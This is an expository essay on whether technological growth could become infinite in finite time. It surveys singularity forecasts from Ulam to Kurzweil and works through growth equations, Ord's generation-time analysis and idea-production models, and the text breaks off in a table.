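# Can Technological Growth Become Infinitely Fast, and Can Progress Be Measured as an Exponential?

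## The claim that technological change is heading towards infinity

The technological singularity is a predicted event or period of runaway technological change, after which human life would no longer resemble its past. In most versions of the prediction, the main cause is artificial intelligence (AI), because machines that can do research would design better machines, which would do the research even faster. The term comes from mathematics, where, as the critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Here the function would be the rate of progress. Whether anything real could grow this way depends on what is growing and by what rule.

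### Fast growth and infinite growth

The *rate of change* of a quantity is how much it increases per unit of time, for example in people or dollars per year. Its *growth rate* is the rate of change divided by the quantity's current size, usually given as a percentage per year. If a town of 1,000 people and a city of a million each gain 50 people in a year, their rates of change are equal, but the town's growth rate is 5 per cent and the city's is 0.005 per cent. *Exponential growth* is growth at a constant growth rate. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, called its *doubling time*.

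Under linear growth, by contrast, the rate of change stays constant. *Machines of Loving Grace* compares two savers, one who earns a dollar a day and one who starts with a dollar and doubles it daily. On day 3, they have $3 and $4. On day 31, the first has $31 and the second has more than $1 billion.

Here is a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years:

| Year | Size | Rate of change (units added over the next year) | Growth rate per year | Logarithm of the size |
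|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 41% | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 13 | 41% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 424 | 41% | 3.0 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 13,573 | 41% | 4.5 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 434,334 | 41% | 6.0 |

The rate of change rises a millionfold in forty years while the growth rate stays constant. Every exponential has a rising rate of change, so a writer who reports that change is accelerating may be telling readers very little.

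The size in year *t* is 2^(*t*/2), which is finite for every *t*. It has 31 digits in year 200 and 151 digits in year 1,000. The size could become infinite at a fixed date only if the doubling time shrank fast enough for an endless series of doublings to fit in before then, which is a much stronger condition than exponential growth.

An exponential also has no point where it "takes off". In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) plotted one on ordinary axes and labelled the bend the "knee of the curve", the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable, soon before it turns explosive. But in the table, the second ten years of the curve are exactly the first ten multiplied by 32. Every stretch is a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length, so the position of the bend depends on where the plot ends: five years before the right-hand edge, the curve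 is always at 18 per cent of its final height. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, makes the same point on his website The Technium, where he says that the moment at which an exponential appears to rise to infinity will always be "just about now".

Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads is a reply of sorts. The lily pads double every few days and cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings later, they have covered the whole lake and killed the fish. Something drastic does happen at a particular time, but the size of the lake sets that time, not the shape of the curve. Anyone who says that a technology has reached its knee therefore needs to identify the limit that corresponds to the size of the lake.

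On a logarithmic axis, the bend disappears. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal additions (1, 2, 3, 4). A number's place on the axis is its logarithm, which is roughly a count of its zeros. The last column of the table rises by 1.5 every ten years, so the points lie on a straight line, and the steepness of the line shows the growth rate. The line would flatten if the growth rate fell and curve upwards if it rose. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on such an axis and found an upward curve. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, though even this kind of growth is finite at every date.

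### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's forecasts

Accounts of the idea usually start with one sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and a founder of modern computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. Ulam offers no date, mechanism or curve, and von Neumann never wrote about the idea.

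The word "essential" may matter, because in mathematics a function near an essential singularity swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value, rather than climbing steadily to infinity. If von Neumann meant the phrase technically, he was talking about history becoming erratic, but he may well have meant nothing so exact. Kurzweil takes the sentence to mean that human progress is exponential, which goes beyond Ulam's words, because "ever accelerating" also fits a quantity that grows only as the square of time.

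The statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all the machines that came after them. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this passage at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. A few years earlier, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had guessed that it would happen in 1978, at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

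The forecasts failed, but the argument does not depend on them. Its main gap is that Good gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but no reason to expect it to be better by any particular amount or to take any particular time to design. If the gains shrink from one machine to the next while the design time stays the same, intelligence could slowly approach a ceiling rather than explode.

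Vinge named the idea the singularity and popularized it. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of writings, dates his first piece on it to January 1983, in *Omni* magazine, and he presented the 1993 essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected the singularity to come from the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the name more because of the limits of our knowledge than because of speed, describing the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded". He thought von Neumann had been speaking of normal progress, which without superhuman minds would yield only a glut of technical riches. Vinge also described how the prediction might fail. Hardware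 performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex work of designing the next generation, and people would look back on the period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

Kurzweil moved the emphasis from one event to a trend. In his 2001 essay, he claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, with the first 100 years of progress taking only 25 calendar years. Both figures follow if every year in a decade is counted at the rate reached by the end of that decade. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the century brings about 15,000 years of progress, and its first 25 years bring 67. This correction doesn't change the order of magnitude of his estimate, and both totals for the century are finite.

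Kurzweil says explicitly that technology will reach a phase in which it "appears to be growing at infinite speed", but that the growth rates will remain mathematically finite, though extraordinarily large. The 2005 book repeats this almost word for word. Oddly, he explains the term singularity by plotting the function 1/*x*, which grows beyond every limit as *x* approaches zero, unlike the curve he forecasts.

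### Nine meanings of one word

By this stage the term covered several different predictions. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), counted nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change, meaning exponential or faster growth of technology
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools
- an intelligence explosion, in Good's sense
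- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon, beyond which present knowledge gives no view of the future
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation
- a complexity disaster, where growing interconnection ends in a crisis
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- infinite progress, where the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time

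Some of these definitions conflict. Under the inflexion-point definition, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends. Others often appear together, and Vinge's essay alone uses several, but any of them could come true without the rest. Sandberg gives the example of machine intelligence that starts very low and rises by the same amount every year. Observers would notice little until it crossed the fairly narrow human range, and superintelligence would then arrive without any acceleration. Accelerating change need not limit prediction either, since a smooth exponential is one of the easiest curves to forecast. Prediction can also fail without growth. In one of the models that Sandberg reviews, supply and demand adjust to each other chaotically, and small uncertainties grow until the forecast is worthless.

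Sandberg writes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The one exception he can suggest is the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, which places an infinite state of information at the final collapse of the universe and has little to do with forecasts about computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, also expresses doubt that anyone working on such models believes a real quantity will become infinite; modellers expect the equations to stop matching reality before then.

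So proving that nothing physical can be infinite refutes almost nobody. Sandberg complains that the name "singularity" has tempted people to dismiss the whole subject for this reason. He compares growth models with theories of gravity, whose infinities mark the limits of the theory but do not discredit it elsewhere. The comparison seems fair as far as it goes, but defenders of a diverging curve concede that it will fail close to the date of divergence, which is where its growth is most dramatic. Unless they can say where the failure begins, the model cannot be used to predict the size of the explosion.

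### What "effectively infinite" could mean

If the infinity is not literal, the claim must be that change will become "infinite for practical purposes", a phrase people use in at least three ways.

The strict sense is *infinite in the mathematics*, which means that a model's quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. Anyone can check a model's equations for this property, which exponential growth lacks. The property matters even to people who expect the model to break down, because a diverging curve and an exponential imply different speeds in the years before the breakdown.

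Kurzweil mostly means that change will become *too fast for people to follow*. He limits the claim to "unenhanced" humans, and expects those who merge with their machines to keep up. The threshold is therefore a finite speed that depends on how quickly people can read, learn and make rules. Exponential growth eventually crosses any such threshold, and the exact level matters little. For the quantity in the table, a threshold a thousand times higher would be crossed only twenty years later. Whether the crossing happens therefore depends mainly on whether the growth lasts long enough. It is also unclear how disruptive the crossing would be. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that no one seemed able to know more than a third of pure mathematics, even in passing. The subject had grown too large for any one person to follow by the 1950s, but mathematicians continued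 to work in it by specialising.

Vinge's view is closer to "too fast to predict beyond", though it has little to do with speed. He holds that people cannot model the plans of minds greater than their own, however slowly those minds might act. When asked what the singularity would be like, he tended to answer by asking why people thought he had called it that. Kurzweil disagrees, and thinks human powers of abstraction are good enough for meaningful statements about what comes after. Vinge's position is hard to reconcile with dating the singularity from a trend line. If present models fail at that point, so does the trend line, which is one of them, and it can't be used to predict how fast anything grows afterwards.

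Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Even if a chart of computer speeds showed that people cannot keep up with new machines, it would not show a date at which anything becomes infinite.

The strength of the case for runaway change depends on three further questions. The first is whether growth can diverge, which requires research to feed back on itself more strongly than Good's argument establishes. The second is whether progress has a measurable size. "Twenty thousand years of progress" assumes that progress comes in amounts, like transistors on a chip or people in a country, which is far from obvious. The third is whether a past curve justifies a forecast. Sometimes it does, for a while. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts how, in the first weeks of 2020, when the United States had reported only a handful of COVID-19 cases, a pseudonymous post extended the exponential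 and warned of hundreds of thousands by the end of March. The warning proved sound within weeks, but if cases had kept growing at the same pace into the summer, they would have exceeded the country's population.

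## When a growing quantity becomes infinite in finite time

To find out whether feedback can drive a quantity to infinity, modellers write down a *differential equation*, a rule that gives the quantity's rate of change from its current size. Let *A* stand for the quantity, which might be the capability of AI systems or the stock of technical knowledge. The usual rule in this literature is

dA/dt = kA^r

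where dA/dt is the rate of change of *A*, *k* sets the overall speed and the exponent *r* sets the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, the size of *A* makes no difference and growth is linear. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles its rate of change, so the growth rate stays at *k* and growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, doubling *A* more than doubles its rate of change, and the growth rate climbs as *A* grows.

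### The date of divergence

Moving every *A* to the left-hand side gives A^(−r) dA = k dt. Adding up both sides (integrating) from the starting size A0 to a later size *A* then gives

(A0^(1−r) − A^(1−r)) / (r − 1) = kt

Suppose that *r* is greater than 1. The exponent 1 − r is then negative, so A^(1−r) shrinks towards zero as *A* grows. However large *A* becomes, the left-hand side stays below A0^(1−r)/(r − 1), which means that *t* stays below

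T = A0^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

*A* therefore passes every finite level before the date *T*, which mathematicians call a *finite-time singularity*. Solving for *A* gives A(t) = A0(1 − t/T)^(−1/(r−1)). For r = 2 this has the form C/(T − t) and is called *hyperbolic growth*, although many writers use that name for every *r* above 1. If *r* is 1, the integral gives log(A/A0) = kt. The logarithm increases without limit as *A* does, so *A* does not become infinite at any finite date. The same is true for every *r* below 1.

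The following table starts from A0 = 1 and sets *k* to 0.347 a year, the value at which an exponential doubles every two years.

| Exponent *r* | First doubling | Each later doubling | Size in year 10 | Size in year 20 | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 41% longer than the last | 7.5 | 20 | never |
| 1 | 2.0 years | the same | 32 | 1,024 | never |
| 1.01 | 2.0 years | 0.7% shorter | 34 | 1,317 | 288 years |
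| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 7% shorter | 70 | 135,000 | 29 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 50% shorter | – | – | 2.9 years |

The last column follows from the third. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so when r is greater than 1 the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion, and their sum is finite even though the doublings never end. For r = 2, the doublings take 1.44 years, 0.72, 0.36 and so on, which add up to 2.9 years.

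The rows for 1 and 1.01 differ by less than a third after twenty years, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most measures of progress. Only the curve for 1.01 diverges, but data from a few decades could not distinguish the two. The divergence seems unimportant in practice because it is 288 years away, and some other part of the process will surely have changed by then. The exponents that matter for forecasts are those clearly above 1.

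### Faster than any exponential, but always finite

Feedback need not follow a power of *A*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers the general rule dA/dt = f(A), where *f* can be any function. At size *A*, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from A0 to infinity therefore takes

T = the integral of 1/f(A) from A0 to infinity

If this integral converges (has a finite value), *A* becomes infinite at the date *T*. Otherwise, *A* is finite at every date. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. He adds that f(A) must stay positive as *A* grows, because growth stops at any size where f(A) is zero.

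Growth that eventually overtakes every exponential needs something weaker, namely that the growth rate f(A)/A rises without limit. This is *super-exponential* growth. With powers of *A*, the two conditions always go together, since any *r* above 1 meets both. With other functions they can come apart, as in

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate here is log A, which has no upper limit as long as *A* starts above 1. To apply the test, write *u* for log A. The integral of 1/(A log A) becomes the integral of 1/u, which is log u, and this too grows without limit. There is no date of divergence. In fact *u* obeys the ordinary exponential equation du/dt = u, so *A* is the exponential of an exponential: A(t) = A0^(e^t). If *A* starts at 2 and the right-hand side carries the same factor of 0.347 as before, *A* squares itself every two years. It goes from 2 to 4, 16,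 256 and 65,536, reaches 4.3 billion in year 10 and has 309 digits in year 20.

However, a slightly faster growth rate can bring the singularity back. Squaring the logarithm, to give A(log A)², does this by making the integral converge. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) instead leaves the integral divergent and produces a triple exponential. The product can be extended indefinitely with log(log(log A)) and so on, and each new factor brings the growth rate closer to the point where a singularity appears.

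Ord argues that the case against growth between exponential and diverging depends on assuming a power law. Under that assumption, even plain exponential growth is what economists would call a "knife-edge" case, because it needs *r* to be exactly 1, and anything between exponential and diverging growth might seem less likely still. But if there are *A* AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because everyone gains a little from everyone else's work, their combined output is proportional to A log A without any fine-tuning of an exponent. Ord accepts that the range between exponential and diverging growth is narrow, and that duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of it.

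### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's forecast of double-exponential growth comes from two equations, which he sets out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

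V = c1 W

dW/dt = c2 V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W. The exponent is 1, so knowledge grows exponentially.

This was too slow for his data, in which the doubling time of computing power fell from three years in the early twentieth century to one year around 2005. He therefore added *N*, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that these grow exponentially as well, so that N = c3e^(c4t). If knowledge grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, then

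dW/dt = c1c2c3 e^(c4t) W

Dividing both sides by *W* shows that the growth rate of knowledge is c1c2c3e^(c4t), which itself rises exponentially. Adding this up from time zero gives the logarithm of W/W0, where W0 is the starting level, and so

W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)(e^(c4t) − 1)]

where exp(x) means e^x. This is the double exponential that he forecast. (The version in Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains a slip. Its printed solution simplifies to exp(Ct²), whose growth rate rises only in a straight line, and Sandberg repeats this form in his survey.)

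The result stays finite only because *N* is outside the feedback loop. Sandberg sees no clear reason to leave it out, since knowledge presumably helps the economy that pays for the computers, and he points out that any positive feedback from *W* to *N* would produce a finite-time singularity. Even if *N* grew only as W^0.01, the exponent would be 1.01. Kurzweil seems to require such feedback in his 2001 statement of the law of accelerating returns, where he wrote that people put more resources into a process as it becomes more effective. If he had included this in the equations, they would have diverged.

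### Moravec's models and the argument over the exponent

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from a more generous assumption about knowledge. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, as when one discovery halves the work in an algorithm and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip. Speed is then V = exp(W). He tried three sources of new knowledge:

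- If people do all the research at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t. This is ordinary exponential growth, as in Moore's law.
- If computers do all of it at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, where *t* counts up from negative values and speed becomes infinite at t = 0.
- If people keep working at a steady pace and computers add to their output, dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0.

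The mixed case, in which people and computers both add knowledge, is the most realistic of the three, but a chart of computer speeds would show no visible sign of the singularity until very late. Suppose that speed would double every two years with people alone. Fourteen years before the singularity, computers are less than 1 per cent faster than they would have been without their own contribution. Two years before it, they add as much knowledge as people do and are twice as fast as they would have been with people alone.

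Moravec thought that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker versions, but the singularity remained when he replaced *W* in the exponential by its square root, or even its fourth root. It also remained with V = W², which he justified by supposing that knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers. With people still contributing, the solution in that case is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Growth fell back to an exponential only when he weakened the link to V = W.

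Moravec (2003) later examined the borderline more carefully in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and started the quantity at 1, which gives the solution (n/(n − t))^n. This diverges at t = n. As *n* grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity comes later, but it disappears only in the limit, where the formula becomes e^t. He reported having been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to cause a singularity. He then found that a single logarithmic factor produces a double exponential, and that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back.

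Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge also discussed which exponent a modeller could defend. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's view that it is difficult to justify any power of knowledge greater than 1, although one could justify multiplying knowledge by its logarithm. Kurzweil's analogy was the internet, whose value to each user grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of users. The total value to *n* users is then proportional to n log n, rather than the n² that Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil adds that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite.

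Neither argument seems strong. The rate at which research adds to knowledge need not follow the same formula as the value of a network to its users. Nobody expects the equation to hold all the way to the singularity, so the infinite knowledge it predicts there is a poor reason to reject it for smaller amounts of knowledge. Moravec at least offers a mechanism for his exponent of 2, though it requires the number of computers to keep pace with knowledge.

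The programmer Hal Finney raised a better objection, which the economist Robin Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list post. Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and larger numbers of computers and people would be harder to coordinate. These effects could prevent a singularity if they were strong enough. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional only to V^p, with *p* below 1, Moravec's V = W² would give an exponent of 2p, and growth would still diverge for any *p* above one half. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, describes a much weaker feedback. In computer chess, exponential improvements in the inputs have brought only linear improvements in play. If machine design is similar, and intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it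 grows only slightly faster than linearly. The equations allow all of these outcomes, so deciding between them requires evidence on how research progress responds to effort.

### Solomonoff's dates

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, was the first of these writers to attach dates to a diverging model. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose that AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, and that the first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years. The tenth doubling, which makes the machines 1,024 times faster, ends about a day and a half before that point.

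The original model is slower, because new researchers cost money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, measured the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, by a number *c* that starts at 1. He used *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and *R* for the yearly spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the initial prices would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. His two equations are

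dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

The first gives the researchers that the money buys. The second makes the growth rate of *x* proportional to the size of the community, and he set *a* to 0.173 so that the cost of computing halves every four years while *c* is 1. Together, the equations imply that x = 1 + a(c² − 1)/(2R), and putting this into the first gives

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

For large *c* the squared term dominates, so the model behaves like a power law with an exponent of 2 and diverges for any positive *R*. Solomonoff put the singularity 4.62 years away for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. An exact solution gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

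He then used this to make a forecast. In 1985 he guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain would cost $10 million. Matching the world's computer scientists would take 10,000 such machines, at a cost of $100 billion. Falling prices would reduce this to $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, which means growth would become infinite in about 2036, if someone has worked out by then how to make the machines think.

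Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations break down near it, and he named continued exponential improvement in computing costs as the critical assumption. He called infinity "a bit high" but considered growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely within the eleven years. In his equations, however, nearly all of this growth comes at the end. The community takes over five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold, and it reaches a hundredfold only six weeks before the singularity. If the equations failed a year before the end, the community would have grown less than twelvefold by then.

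### Feedback that comes in rounds

All the equations so far assume that an improvement starts to speed up research immediately. Ord objects that real feedback takes time to go around the loop. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. That delay is too short to matter in practice, but when one AI system designs and trains the next, a step can take months or years.

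To see how much this matters, count in rounds. Let A_n be the quantity after *n* rounds, with each round adding an amount that depends on the current size:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² diverges after exactly one unit of time. If each round takes one unit of time, the stepwise version has reached 2 by then. It continues to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is roughly double-exponential growth. It never becomes infinite, whatever *f* is, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

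A quantity can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds become shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the rounds shrink towards zero, but too slowly to produce infinity. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period (12,366 in the first ten years). If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

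Ord states the result as a theorem. When growth comes in rounds, *A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times have a finite sum, which he calls the *Zeno condition*, after the ancient paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps
- A_n eventually passes every finite level as *n* increases, which he calls the *boundlessness condition*

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so *A* is still finite then. If A_n stays below a ceiling, it cannot become infinite even after infinitely many rounds. If the sum is finite and A_n has no ceiling, all the rounds finish within a finite total time, and *A* passes any given level during one of them, so it passes every level before that time is up.

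Easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other, and Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the division is. In the first, round *n* takes time 1/n and multiplies *A* by 2^A. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, but there is no singularity. In the second, round *n* takes time 1/n^1.01, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to *A*, but there is a singularity.

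If the first round of each process takes one year, the first process reaches its 620-digit number after about two years. The second diverges after about 100 years, but one year before then it has gone through about 10^200 rounds and *A* has risen by only 461. For any practical purpose, the first process is the explosive one, even though it has no singularity. A proof that growth does or doesn't diverge is therefore a poor guide to how large the quantity becomes in the period anyone cares about.

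### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

The theorem also separates generation time from doubling time, which are easy to confuse because both fall when growth accelerates. Suppose that every round takes a year and squares *A*, which starts at 2. *A* doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. The doubling time halves after each year, rather than after each doubling as in Solomonoff's series. Since every round still takes a year, the total time has no limit. A doubling time that falls towards zero therefore shows that growth is super-exponential, but not that *A* becomes infinite in finite time.

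Rising growth rates also do not prove that a quantity will become infinite in finite time. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, a modeller who used the power-law equation might conclude that growth was hyperbolic. But Ord notes that if the pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as exp(0.05t²), with *t* in months, and would not become infinite at any finite time. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, in an abstract written well after 1985, Solomonoff said that the move towards the singularity would begin when AI played a significant part in shortening the time in which computing costs halve. On Ord's argument, AI playing that part would show that the feedback had become important, but not that it was leading to a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to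 report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

Ord's conclusion also holds if thousands of research projects overlap instead of proceeding in neat rounds. He also considers a continuous equation with a delay, in which the rate of change today depends on the size of *A* some fixed time ago. Over any period as long as the delay, the rate of change depends only on values from before that period. Those values are finite, so *A* cannot become infinite within the period. A singularity again requires the delay to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

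### Growth with a floor on the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains many feedback loops that run at very different speeds. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. Ord argues that even the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the slower parts stayed the same, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. This judgement about AI seems reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

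Any floor, however low, rules out a singularity. It does not rule out very fast growth. Suppose that each round doubles *A*, that the first takes a year and that each later round is 10 per cent shorter. Without a floor, the rounds sum to ten years and *A* then becomes infinite. With one, growth settles into an exponential:

| Shortest possible round | Floor reached after | Size of *A* by then | Size in year 10 | Growth per year from then on |
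|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | never | – | infinite | – |
| one week | 9.8 years | 275 billion | 141 trillion | 4.5 quadrillion-fold |
| one month | 9.2 years | 17 million | 8.6 billion | 4,096-fold |
| three months | 7.7 years | 16,384 | 8.4 million | 16-fold |

In the last row, growth is no faster than one doubling every three months, and *A* has still grown more than eight-million-fold in a decade.

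Ord derives from this a likely course for an intelligence explosion. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a machine pace, until some ceiling on capability slows it. This assumes that each round improves *A* by a constant proportion. If each round added only a constant amount, growth would be linear once the generation time reached its minimum. Ord does not find the absence of a singularity reassuring, because even if automation only made everything happen ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

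### Using a model that must eventually fail

If the generation time has a floor, every model with a singularity eventually fails, though it may still be the best model for most of the way. In the table, the rule without a floor and the rule with a floor of one week give identical results for 9.8 years. A forecaster who left out the floor would correctly predict 38 doublings and be wrong only about the last ten weeks. A forecaster who avoided infinities by extending the first year's growth as an exponential would expect *A* to have grown about 900-fold after 9.8 years, instead of 275-billion-fold.

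Ord defends diverging models by noting that scientists use exponentials for the early part of processes they know will level off, and he sees no reason to treat hyperbolas differently. A hyperbola may fit for only a short time, but it rises so steeply that it can cover an enormous range of sizes in that time. Sandberg similarly criticizes economists who choose their equations to keep growth from exploding. He cites a paper that accepts a power law for knowledge only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 fails the first test and an exponent below 1 fails the second, so only exponential growth is left. As Sandberg says, there is little reason to demand that such a simplified model hold for all time.

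Used this way, the model no longer predicts that the quantity becomes infinite, and *T* is useful mainly as the date by which something outside the equation must have begun to control the growth.

It is also hard to tell whether a quantity is on such a curve. The blow-up condition and the Zeno condition both depend on growth all the way to infinity, and slow growth over one range can be offset by faster growth over another. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity unless one assumes the form of the equation. He would still count a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for explosive growth, and one below 1 as evidence against it. But he also wants to know whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how far and how quickly the generation time can shrink.

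## Whether research can speed itself up fast enough

The exponent *r* combines several facts about research that economists try to measure separately. Their equation for the production of ideas, the *idea production function*, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of a technology, such as the number of calculations that a dollar buys. *L* is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make progress only 68 per cent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures *diminishing returns to research*, the tendency of each further advance to need more effort than the last. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

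growth rate of A = δL^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep the growth rate constant for ever. If β is 0.5, the growth rate they can achieve falls by 29 per cent with each doubling of *A*, and if β is 1, it falls by half.

Existing ideas also help people find new ones, which lowers β, so β could in principle be negative. But economists have two main reasons to expect a positive value. People may find the easiest ideas first ("fishing out"), and each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute (the "burden of knowledge"). *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) points out that AI might escape the burden of knowledge, since it could absorb far more of the literature than a person can. It would still face fishing out, because AI doesn't change which ideas are there to be found.

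With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers does. If that number grows at a rate of *n* per year, the growth rate of *A* settles at λn/β. With λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and 4 per cent more researchers every year, technology grows by 6 per cent a year, but this growth fades if the number of researchers stops rising. A long exponential record in some technology is therefore not evidence that its research speeds itself up, because companies may only have kept adding researchers.

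### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that *A* measures the efficiency of their software. Doubling *A* lets the same computers do twice as much research, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

where *k* collects the constants. By the solution of the power-law equation, growth diverges if λ is greater than β. It is exponential if they are equal and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. In words, each doubling of *A* provides twice as many researchers, and the question is whether they more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

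The table uses λ = 0.75 and shows one case on each side of the threshold, first with a fixed number of researchers and then with a number that grows with *A*. All four rows start at *A* = 1 with the same growth rate, and *A* would double every two years if that rate stayed constant.

| β | Research effort | Exponent on *A* | Each later doubling | Size in year 10 | Size in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
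| 0.5 | fixed | 0.5 | 41% longer | 7.5 | 20 |
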